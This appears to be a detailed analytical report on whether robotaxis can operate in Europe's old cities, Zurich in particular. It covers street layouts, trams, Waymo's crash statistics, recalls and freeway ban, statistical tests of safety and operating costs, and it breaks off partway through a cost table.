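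This may be what happened in Gothenburg, Sweden, on 25 May 2026, an automated bus's first day carrying passengers there. The bus braked and a tram hit it from behind, according to Brussels Signal (2026). It had been driving in the city since the end of March, and a driver was aboard to take over if necessary. OECD's *Self-Driving Bus Collides with Tram on First Passenger Day in Gothenburg* (2026) records damage and disruption but no injuries. According to EVMagz, the collision happened about an hour after the service began.

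The operator evidently knew that the bus could brake sharply. According to Gadget Review's *Sweden’s Autonomous Bus Lasted Exactly One Passenger Trip Before Tram Collision*, a notice on the bus warned other drivers to keep their distance for that reason. The collision doesn't prove that the software made a mistake, since a human driver also has to brake for a child in the road, and a tram driver should leave enough space.

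But driving among trams is demanding enough that Gothenburg has extra rules for bus drivers. *TRI-Buss* (2024), an instruction from the city's urban environment department (Stadsmiljöförvaltningen), supplements the traffic code for all drivers of scheduled buses, partly to prevent conflicts with trams. A company that taught its system only the traffic code would miss these rules.

The Swedish transport authority later revoked the bus's test permit. Its safety assessment concluded that the operator had not adequately dealt with risks already identified, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026). Someone listing the reasons for Europe's delay would probably put this case under "regulation", although the authority acted because of how the bus drove.

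### People on foot and on bicycles

Old city centres are full of people who do not keep to lanes. Kaity Fischer of Wayve, Uber's partner in London, says in The Star's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026) that London has ten times as many vulnerable road users as San Francisco. She gives no basis for the number, and her company benefits if London looks hard for self-driving cars, but it is plausible that London has more. heise online's *Waymo in London* also cites delivery bikes in unpredictable places and the lack of strict jaywalking laws.

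A robotaxi that treats everyone at the kerb as about to step out will stop all the time, but one that waits for clear proof that somebody is crossing may brake too late. Steve McNamara, who heads London's taxi association, thinks robotaxis are far too cautious. He told AFP that in parts of London one would be "sitting there until Christmas Day" because it waits for a completely clear road before pulling out.

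McNamara speaks for drivers who would lose work to robotaxis, so he isn't neutral. But the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also reports evidence of hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres that caused risk. Waymo says its system can detect the tiny movements that show a pedestrian is about to cross. If this works reliably on a busy street, the car can keep moving past people who are just standing there, which would answer much of McNamara's objection.

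### Where to stop, and what lies round the corner

Taxi drivers in old towns often drop passengers where stopping isn't allowed and drive off when someone honks, but a robotaxi company can't plan its service around breaking the rules. In the 5.5-metre street, a car that stops in the remaining lane blocks everyone behind it. The robotaxi has to stop at a legal place nearby that doesn't block traffic, so the passenger may sometimes have to walk.

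Waymo has started to collect data in London on where robotaxis should stop. Koopman's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* quotes Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, on a pub where some customers want to get out at the door and others prefer a spot a block away because the street is so crowded. The Furttal and AmiGo trials avoid most of the difficulty by using fixed stops, so they will reveal little about whether a robotaxi can find a good stopping place by itself.

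Old buildings often stand right at the edge of the road and hide whatever is coming round the corner, so a car has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If a robotaxi reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², and a pedestrian could appear five metres ahead, it can go no faster than 18 km/h. At that speed it covers 2.5 metres before it brakes and another 2.5 while braking. At 30 km/h it would need 11 metres to stop. A human driver who takes a full second to react would have to slow to about 13 km/h, so a robotaxi might have an advantage at blind corners if its designers accept the low speed.

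High walls also block or reflect satellite signals, which can shift a calculated position by several metres. This would be serious for a car that relied on satellites to stay in its lane, but it should be the least of the listed problems for Waymo. Its cars use their map to stay in lane, and an old street's irregular façades give them plenty of fixed shapes to compare with the map.

### Snow, cobbles and roadworks

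Snow covers lane markings and kerbs, and it makes narrow streets narrower. A heap 40 centimetres wide along the kerb would reduce the 3.5-metre lane to 3.1 metres. But snow also falls on newer cities, including Denver, where Waymo recently opened. In Switzerland, FEDRO records that the permit for the automated bus in Schaffhausen covered every day of the year, with no restriction for snowfall or heavy rain. The bus had a safety driver, so FEDRO's willingness to allow this doesn't show that the system could manage such weather alone.

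ASTRA also lists two automated shuttles that ran in the city of Bern from 2019 to 2021, on a route with cobblestones and a 15% gradient. Neither feature prevented a supervised trial, even with the technology of the time.

Roadworks are more awkward because they make the map out of date. Fischer says London has 20 times as many as San Francisco, though this is again Wayve's own comparison. Old cities may have more roadworks, but Waymo has also had trouble with them on much simpler roads. It had to recall nearly 4,000 cars after several drove into closed construction areas on American highways.

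### How robotaxis have coped so far

Experience on real streets is a better test of the claim than a list of difficulties. These are the most relevant projects:

| Place | Scale | Could a person aboard take over? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (Waymo) | More than 1,200 cars in and around the city | No | Standoffs in narrow streets |
| London (Wayve and Uber) | 12 to 15 cars at the launch in September 2026 | Yes | Hesitant driving in London generally, not tied to Wayve |
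| London (Waymo) | About 24 cars in January 2026, no public rides | Yes | Repeated reversing in a narrow street |
| Hamburg (MOIA) | Passenger pilot since July 2026 | Yes | Confusing signals and stops in earlier tests |
| Zagreb (Verne) | Nine cars at the launch in April 2026 | Yes, except on one 22 km route | Unnecessary slowing |
| Arbon | One bus on a line with nine stops | Yes, in the first two of three steps | No known collision |

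San Francisco provides the strongest evidence because Waymo runs a large driverless service there. Omer Keilaf, who heads the lidar maker Innoviz, concluded in Fortune (2025) that if Waymo can handle the city's slopes, tight streets and congestion, "then Europe’s streets aren’t an excuse". Keilaf sells sensors to carmakers, so he has an interest in being optimistic. However, Fortune (2026) points out that San Francisco's streets form a grid, whereas London's spread out in a web that dates back to Roman times.

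San Francisco has trams, cable cars, cyclists and steep hills, so Waymo's record there is relevant to how its cars handle them. But compared with Europe's old cities, it has fewer crooked lanes where a driver can't see the next 20 metres.

Even so, its few very narrow streets have caused trouble. On 6 December 2025, two Waymo cars apparently touched on a tight dead-end street, and a third stopped when it came upon them, according to Hoodline (2025). A second video seems to show a Waymo employee arriving to deal with the cars. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* describes how all three stood still and held up traffic. The service in the area carries well over a million passengers a month, so one incident doesn't show that such incidents are common, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many go unfilmed.

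London is a closer match for Europe's old centres, but Wayve launched there with only 15 cars according to The Irish Times, or 12 according to The Londoner. Popa explains that the private hire licence requires a safety driver however good the software is, so the drivers' presence is weak evidence of how well the cars drive. A better measure would be how often the drivers have to step in.

One account suggests that narrow streets sometimes do stop automated vehicles. Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver, told The Irish Times about a traffic jam near Tower Bridge in August. Two automated vehicles had come face to face on a one-lane road, and neither could get out until the safety drivers took over. Farrelly didn't say whose vehicles they were, and he competes with them for passengers. But videos from San Francisco show the same kind of failure, which makes his account believable.

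Waymo had about 24 cars in London in January 2026, all driven by people, according to Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026). Later, residents of Shoreditch complained that its cars kept reversing down a narrow residential street at night. Panigrahi explained to Koopman that the cars had been collecting data and that few customers would order a ride to that street. Waymo now has enough data from the area and avoids it. This solves the problem for the neighbours but doesn't show that the cars can serve such a street, and a company that avoids every awkward lane can run a smooth service without covering the old town.

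MOIA, Volkswagen's mobility company, offers weaker evidence about old streets because fire and war destroyed much of Hamburg's historic centre, and the city closed its tram network in 1978. The mistakes reported there could have happened anywhere. In Messe Frankfurt's *A new future market* (2025), a cyclist describes a van that signalled right, stayed in the left lane, stopped repeatedly and held up the cars behind it. *The Volkswagen robotaxi that wants to rival Waymo and Tesla* (Wilmot, 2025) describes a ride in which the vehicle steered carefully around a delivery vehicle and straight into oncoming traffic. Both reports are from 2025, before the passenger pilot, so the software may have improved. The second mistake is still relevant to old towns, where parked vans often leave no room to try again.

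Zagreb has gone furthest in Europe with robotaxis. Verne, a Croatian company, started a paid service there in April 2026, using cars with technology from China's Pony.ai and safety operators aboard. *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by September the fleet had driven more than 200,000 kilometres in automated mode and Verne had begun to carry invited passengers with no operator in the car. Zagreb has trams and a medieval upper town, but the driverless route runs 22 kilometres between a business district and the airport, and much of it is probably on larger roads. Cars in the normal service area, which covers more than 100 square kilometres, still need operators.

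The known problems in Zagreb are mild. EVwire describes a car that slowed to 40 km/h where 70 was appropriate, and Verne's chief executive admitted that such faults take a very long time to fix. The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026) describes a robotaxi that correctly stopped suddenly when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. Verne reported no collisions at that time, but tens of thousands of kilometres are too few to draw strong conclusions about safety.

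The closest example of the kind of street Industriemagazin referred to is in Arbon, a small town on Lake Constance. An automated bus runs a regular line there through what ASTRA calls the narrow old town. The bus is 8.3 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, considerably wider than a Jaguar. In the 3.5-metre lane of the earlier example, it would have 50 centimetres on each side.

The bus may drive itself at no more than 30 km/h. The Schaffhausen bus had the same limit on an ordinary public road, so the old town may not be the reason for it. A more important difference from a robotaxi is that the bus always takes the same route, so the operator can check every corner and bottleneck in advance. Under the permit, which runs from July 2025 to July 2028, a safety driver stays aboard until the third step, when an attendant still remains to look after passengers. The bus uses software from Adastec, the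 company that supplied the bus in Gothenburg. Arbon has no trams, so the weakness that may have caused the Swedish collision would not necessarily show up there.

None of these projects has carried passengers through medieval lanes without anyone aboard who could take over. The absence of serious failures there therefore doesn't prove that robotaxis can manage these streets, but it doesn't support the magazine's headline either, because companies have not yet tried and failed.

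### What fits the delays best

Most trials on easier roads still use safety drivers, which suggests that narrow streets aren't the main cause of Europe's delay. The Furttal and AmiGo cars drive through villages and on country roads, and both trials still had safety drivers in autumn 2026. Uber's pilot in Munich is in the north of the city rather than its historic centre, and it also starts with a safety person aboard, according to Autohaus' *Uber startet Pilotprojekt*.

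The companies' choices also suggest that old cities are not the biggest hurdle. Euronews (2026) reports that Uber and its partner Autobrains gave Munich's dense urban infrastructure as a reason for going there, along with the nearby carmakers and German law. They would be unlikely to advertise dense streets if they expected those streets to stop them, although companies do like to make their plans sound ambitious.

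Part of London's delay is clearly legal. A permit for driverless rides there requires the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. By October, the authority had not published its promised guidance on how it would decide, or said when it would publish it. BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) reports that Sarfraz Maredia, who runs Uber's robotaxi business, told AP in September that the approval process was "still playing out". Analysts quoted by The Irish Times think a wider rollout may have to wait until 2027 or even 2028.

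The Londoner warns against blaming the missing guidance alone. After two weeks of interviews, its reporter described infighting at Transport for London, the limits of the technology and a power struggle involving the Green Party at City Hall. This fits the other evidence from London better than a purely legal explanation, since the cars do hesitate. But even if the cars drove perfectly, Uber and Wayve would still need the permit.

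Germany shows that a law isn't enough. It already allows robotaxis in principle, as Kizilirmak (2026) points out in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, but Hamburg's cars still have safety drivers. "Regulation" covers two kinds of delay here. Either the car is ready and the company is waiting for an authority to write its rules or process an application, or the rules are clear and the company can't yet prove that its car meets them. London has had a lot of the first kind. The Furttal looks more like the second, because FEDRO had already granted the permit and set out the phases.

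Lawmakers can shorten only the delays caused by approval rules. The European Union plans a "testbed" that would spare companies separate approval in every country, according to AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis*. This would save a company like Waymo paperwork when it moves from Munich to another EU city, but it wouldn't help its cars get past an oncoming van in a narrow lane.

Strong public transport is a less convincing explanation. Lahiri argues in *The challenges companies face to launch robotaxis in Europe* that public transport has shifted European cities' attention from ride-hailing towards services that connect with buses and trains. That could reduce demand and make city governments less welcoming. London wants 80% of journeys to be made without a car, and its assembly committee has asked for the power to limit robotaxi fleets, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More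 Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). But Waymo chose London, Munich and Madrid for its first European services even though all three have extensive public transport, so it evidently expects enough customers there.

Funding explains more about which companies are leading than about when services start. All About Industries notes that mainly American and Chinese companies are developing automated services while capital flows out of Germany. Lahiri mentions that high hardware costs ended an alliance between Volkswagen and the supplier Bosch. This helps explain why no German carmaker has a service like Waymo's, but not why Waymo, which has billions to spend, is behind schedule in London. At most, Waymo may have preferred to put its limited number of cars into American cities where it already knew the authorities.

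Concern for taxi drivers' jobs is another hurdle, and it isn't specific to old cities. London has more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers, and Shihao Fu, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, told The Irish Times that politics could slow robotaxis "even if the technology is ready". The same article reports that in February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul scaled back plans to allow robotaxis in New York State outside New York City after taxi drivers objected.

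The approval process, including the proof it demands, is therefore the explanation that best fits the delays. Old streets add to them by making that proof harder to provide, most of all in London. But wide roads don't guarantee smooth operation. In Wuhan, a technical problem disrupted traffic in April 2026 and led China to pause new permits, according to Lahiri. China had resumed granting them by July, whereas Gothenburg's trial is on hold indefinitely. The time an authority waits after a failure may delay robotaxis more than the street layout does.

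### Zurich's old town and its trams

Zurich's medieval centre would be a smaller obstacle than it looks on a map, because much of it is a pedestrian zone closed to ordinary cars. A robotaxi would normally have to drop passengers at the edge. Waymo could also apply for an operating area that excludes the old town. Either limit would make trips there harder for people with heavy luggage or a walking frame, but wouldn't prevent a service in the rest of the city.

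The 5.5-metre street is more typical of Zurich's residential districts, where people park along the kerb and the speed limit is often 30 km/h. Some of these streets are steep, and snow makes them narrower in winter. Waymo couldn't exclude them all as easily as the old town, because many of its customers would live there. Any problems in Zurich are therefore more likely to resemble the standoffs in San Francisco and London than a car stuck in a medieval alley.

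Trams are the more serious local problem. They run through most parts of the city, and on some streets cars drive on the tracks. The newest trams are about 43 metres long. At some stops, passengers step off onto the roadway, and cars must wait until they have crossed. A robotaxi in Zurich would deal with trams on a large share of its rides, but might only occasionally meet an oncoming car in a single-lane street.

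A car that gets stuck on the tracks also holds up many more people than one stuck in a side street. Suppose two tram lines share a track and each runs every seven and a half minutes in both directions. A robotaxi that blocks one direction for ten minutes would stop two or three trams, possibly with several hundred passengers aboard. In both current Swiss robotaxi trials, a remote driver may steer a blocked car to a safe stop at no more than 5 km/h. This should be fast enough if the connection works and the driver takes over promptly, because the car may need to move only a few metres to clear the tracks.

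The current Swiss trials do little to prepare robotaxis for trams. The Furttal has none, so WeRide can't learn there how its cars would behave in front of a tram in central Zurich. Waymo has more relevant experience from San Francisco, but it would have to teach its system the Swiss priority rules and show that its cars don't brake sharply and unnecessarily when a tram is behind them. Zurich's frequent trams would make this quick to test. A car with a safety driver could meet dozens of them in a day, and the trial's records would include each unnecessary stop on the tracks.

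## How safe are Waymo's cars, and would that record carry over to Zurich?

On American city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers over the same distance, and an outside study supports this. Some of that advantage would probably carry over to Zurich, but the American percentages would not, because Swiss roads are already safer. A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive for about 84 years without a death to show that it is no deadlier than Swiss traffic. Statistics other than deaths could give a useful answer much sooner.

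### What Waymo counts

The newest figures come from a public web page where Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. They cover 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) driven with nobody at the wheel, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison excludes freeways.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Average human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
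|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

Some of the counts were calculated from Waymo's percentages, so they may be off by one or two. The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the human figures. They are widest where crashes are few.

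Waymo counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. It takes the crashes from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The human benchmark takes more work:

1. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and distances driven from the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.
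2. It weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.
3. For the "any injury" category, it adds crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA puts these at 32% of injury crashes.

The second step can change the result a lot. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 2.4 would then be 50% below the benchmark, but only 14% below the human average of 2.8.

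Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by the distance driven makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's research programme. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. In the newer data, Waymo compares best with human drivers at junctions, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. It compares worst in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169. These make up nearly half of its injury crashes and are relevant to Zurich, where the vehicle behind may be a tram.

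### An outside check

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body financed by American car insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

Its researchers went through the crash reports of all robotaxi companies and removed duplicates and cases where no real crash had happened. They then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of the crashes that did involved a driverless Waymo. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, allowing only for chance.

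The two sources agree well on injuries overall but differ more on individual cities. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The studies count different crashes over different years, so their figures needn't match. However, San Francisco's 90% depends on an unusually high human benchmark, more than three times the one for Phoenix, so it would be unwise to base a forecast for another city on it.

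### Objections to the figures

Waymo analyses its own safety, which is an obvious reason for caution. The company replies that it publishes the underlying data, so other people can repeat the calculation. It could in theory leave out crashes, but NHTSA requires reports of all crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and can act against a company that withholds them. IIHS's similar result on injuries answers this concern better, although it also depends on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to disclose. David Harkey, the institute's president, accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but thinks the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

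Under-reporting by human drivers has a larger effect on the estimated benefit. The correction assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human injury figure by almost half. Without it, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% rather than 82%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries are uncorrected, so they understate Waymo's advantage if human drivers fail to report some of those crashes.

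Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary American traffic would produce only about three over the whole distance Waymo has driven. Waymo therefore reports deaths and serious injuries as a single category. Its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

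Waymo's Californian cars also drive nearly half their miles without a rider to injure, which must account for some of the reduction in injuries. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. Injuries to pedestrians fell even more.

ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that the human average includes very old cars without modern safety equipment. The Zurich reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined this using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those built from 2018 to 2021, so the cars' age explains very little of the difference. ArenaEV also quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who thinks Waymo has driven far enough for accurate comparisons.

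Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a harder problem in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so some of the miles in its safety record were driven by systems that no longer exist. Waymo answers, correctly, that most of the miles are recent because its fleet has grown so fast, but the average could still hide a new fault for months. The sixth-generation system that Waymo might bring to Europe has also had much less time on the road than the fifth.

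### Recalls and federal investigations

Several known faults in Waymo's cars barely show up in the crash statistics. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall with NHTSA. For Waymo, a recall usually means a software update, which it can install itself because it owns all the cars.

The school bus problem has lasted longest. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped correctly but set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over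 school bus safety violations* (2026).

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. That is mildly encouraging, though a car can break the rule without anyone issuing a ticket.

In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles over freeway construction zones. On 19 November, it filed two more recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

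One of the November recalls concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

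NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently, are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. The car may not have been at fault, since a child who runs out from behind a parked car may be too close for either a human driver or a computer to stop in time. The investigators can examine how fast the car was going and whether it should have been prepared for children there, which can't be learned from a crash count.

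### Why Waymo left the freeways

Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from all US freeways in November 2026 because they kept driving into lanes closed for construction. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned them from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. A car that gave too much priority to avoiding a slow vehicle, for example, might leave an open lane and end up among road workers.

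Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. According to the filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Sataua says the gradual return began in late July. The filing is the better source for the first trips, and the later date may refer to trips with passengers.

The fix did not solve the problem. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 6 November another Waymo tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the hard shoulder before an officer blocked its way.

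Waymo says that none of these freeway events caused a collision or an injury. The DMV nevertheless called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo and the DMV can both be right. The spring and autumn recalls together describe 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones. None of them would appear in a table of crashes, but one collision with a group of road workers could kill several people.

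As of 30 November, Waymo had not finished a remedy and was testing on freeways only with specialists at the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not set a date for a decision.

The 82% and 95% reductions cover only surface streets, so the freeway ban doesn't contradict them. It is more worrying for Zurich that Waymo twice reported a software fix and the same kind of incident continued. Even if a service there avoided the motorway to the airport, it would still encounter roadworks and police officers directing traffic at junctions.

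### From American streets to Swiss ones

The best reason to expect the record to carry over is that Waymo's own crash rate varies little between very different cities. These are the injury crashes per million kilometres, converted from Waymo's figures:

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Phoenix | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| San Francisco | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| Atlanta | 0.50 | 4.0 |
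| Los Angeles | 0.53 | 1.5 |

San Francisco is much denser than Phoenix and has far more pedestrians. The benchmark rate for human drivers is more than three times as high there as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate is only about a fifth higher. If Waymo's system had only learned to drive on Phoenix's wide roads, it should have done much worse in San Francisco.

However, all five cities are in one country, with similar signs and driving habits. Waymo says that none of them gets significant snow, so the comparison includes almost no winter driving. Zurich also differs from all five because it has more trams and old streets that create driving problems.

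The rules at junctions differ too. In many of Zurich's 30 km/h zones there are no lights or stop signs, and drivers must give way to traffic from the right. In the US, similar junctions often have four-way stops, and drivers may usually turn right at a red light after stopping. Zurich's rules are easy to program, but it is harder to predict which local drivers will ignore them. Waymo's advantage is largest at junctions, and the 96% reduction there may not carry over to a city with different rules.

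Swiss roads don't have school buses with stop arms, so that fault would not matter in Zurich. But Waymo's cars have had related trouble judging when it is safe to set off again, which might matter at tram stops where passengers cross the roadway.

Zurich's different mix of road users could make Waymo's safety record there better or worse. Waymo's large reductions in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are encouraging for a city where many people walk and cycle. But those reductions are based on 16 crashes, and a car that meets three times as many cyclists per kilometre may well have more crashes with them, even if it handles each encounter equally well.

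The main reason not to apply the percentages to Zurich is that Switzerland has a lower crash rate. In 2024, 250 people died on Swiss roads and about 3,800 were seriously injured, while motor vehicles drove roughly 70 billion kilometres. That is 3.6 deaths per billion kilometres, about half the American rate of 7.5.

A rough comparison of injury crashes shows how much the benchmark matters. Swiss police record about 18,000 a year. If each involved 1.8 vehicles, as in the United States, the rate would be 0.46 per million kilometres, only slightly above Waymo's 0.42. But the Swiss figure includes motorways, where injuries are rare for the distance driven, and omits unreported crashes. A fair benchmark for Zurich's streets would be higher, perhaps much higher, so the similar rates don't show that Waymo is no safer than Swiss drivers. No one has calculated a benchmark for Zurich in the way Waymo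 does for American cities.

Serious injuries allow a clearer comparison. Waymo has had three crashes with a serious injury or death, or seven per billion kilometres, though with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20. In Switzerland, 58 people per billion kilometres die or suffer serious injuries. The two countries define a serious injury somewhat differently, and Waymo's figure is for crashes while the Swiss one is for people. Even so, the gap is wide enough that Waymo would probably do better than Swiss drivers if it kept its American rate.

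### How far would a fleet have to drive?

Safety is hardest to show for deaths. A fleet that drives n kilometres without a death may just have been lucky, so its true death rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is r deaths per kilometre, the chance of no deaths is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n.

To show that it is no worse than the Swiss average, the fleet must bring this limit down to 3.6 deaths per billion kilometres:

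n = 3 ÷ (3.6 deaths per billion km) ≈ 840 million km

How long this takes depends on how far each car drives. Hubbard's count of remote-help stops implies that Waymo's cars in California covered about 53 million kilometres between July and September 2026. With roughly 2,150 cars, that is 270 kilometres per car per day, or about 100,000 kilometres a year. A fleet of 100 cars would drive 10 million kilometres a year and take 84 years. A thousand cars would take a little over eight years, but that would be a very large fleet for Zurich.

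Different assumptions change how long the test would take, but not enough to make it practical. If the target were based on a year with 210 Swiss road deaths, it would be 3.0 deaths per billion kilometres, and the fleet would need 100 years. Counting vehicles involved in fatal crashes, as Waymo does for other crashes, would raise the human rate and shorten the test. If an average fatal crash involved 1.5 vehicles, 100 cars would need 56 years. A single death during the original test would lengthen it from 84 years to 133, even if another driver had caused the death.

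Even a very safe fleet could easily fail to drive 840 million kilometres without a death. If robotaxis had 80% fewer deaths per kilometre than Swiss traffic, they would still average 0.6 deaths over that distance, and the chance of having none would be only 55%.

Waymo's American driving doesn't provide the missing evidence either. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, 437 million kilometres would give an upper limit of 6.9 deaths per billion kilometres, just below the American average and nearly twice the Swiss one. At its current rate, the fleet would pass 840 million kilometres in about another year, but on American roads.

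### Faster measures

Counting serious injuries as well as deaths shortens the test to about five years. At a rate of 58 per billion kilometres, a fleet would have to drive 52 million kilometres without either. If Waymo kept its American rate in Zurich, it would have about a 70% chance of doing so.

Counting the crashes that people would normally report to the police could show within a year whether Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in Zurich. In the IIHS study, Waymo had about 0.8 of these crashes per million kilometres and human drivers about 2.5. If both rates applied in Zurich, 100 cars would have eight crashes in their first year, against 25 for human drivers over the same distance. The 95% upper limit for a count of eight is about 14, clearly below 25. The comparison would need a human crash rate for the same streets, which the city's police records should provide. Fewer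 minor crashes wouldn't necessarily mean fewer deaths, since the two can have different causes.

Insurance claims would avoid some of the reporting problems, and Swiss insurers already know how often ordinary cars cause damage. Swiss Re's first study with Waymo found 76% fewer property damage claims after only 3.8 million miles, a distance that 100 cars could cover in about seven months. Claims mostly reflect crashes for which the insured car was responsible, so they are a weaker measure of how often other road users hit a robotaxi.

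Waymo could also test its software on simulations of serious crashes that have happened in Zurich, including those with trams. Its researchers have already reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and put the Waymo system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The Zurich result would depend on how realistically the other road users behaved in the simulator, so someone outside Waymo should check it.

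The quickest way to measure safety around trams would be to compare how often tram drivers have to brake hard for robotaxis and for ordinary cars. Hard braking is only a rough guide to injuries, but a high rate would be a reason to stop the cars and correct the software before anyone was badly hurt.

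## What would robotaxis change for Zurich's traffic, public transport and taxi drivers?

Robotaxis could become much cheaper than taxis in Zurich, but a person travelling alone would probably still pay less on the tram. A fleet of 100 cars would hardly affect the city's traffic. Simulations of much larger fleets show more driving overall, because the cars run empty between customers and some of their passengers would otherwise take a tram or bus. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would lose work, and new jobs in depots and control centres would probably replace only part of it.

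### What a kilometre would cost

The best-known cost estimate for Zurich comes from ETH, the city's technical university. *Multidimensional Mobility Behavior Today and in a Future with Automated Vehicles* (Becker, 2020) puts the cost of an ordinary taxi at $2.76 per passenger-kilometre and that of an automated electric one at $0.42. The driver accounts for 87% of the ordinary taxi's cost, which explains most of the difference.

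The estimate uses 2016 prices, and two of its assumptions now look far too optimistic. It adds only $5,000 per car for automation and nothing for remote operators. Waymo's Jaguar costs about $175,000, of which $100,000 is for sensors and computers, according to om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026). According to the same article, the newer Zeekr van will cost perhaps $75,000 in total.

A rough estimate for 2026 can combine these vehicle prices with Becker's other costs. Suppose each car drives 270 kilometres a day, as Waymo's do in California, and has a rider aboard for 140 of them. At 80 centimes to the dollar, the newer van would cost this much to run in Zurich:

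| Item | Assumption | Francs per car per day | Francs per km with a rider |
|---|---|---|---|
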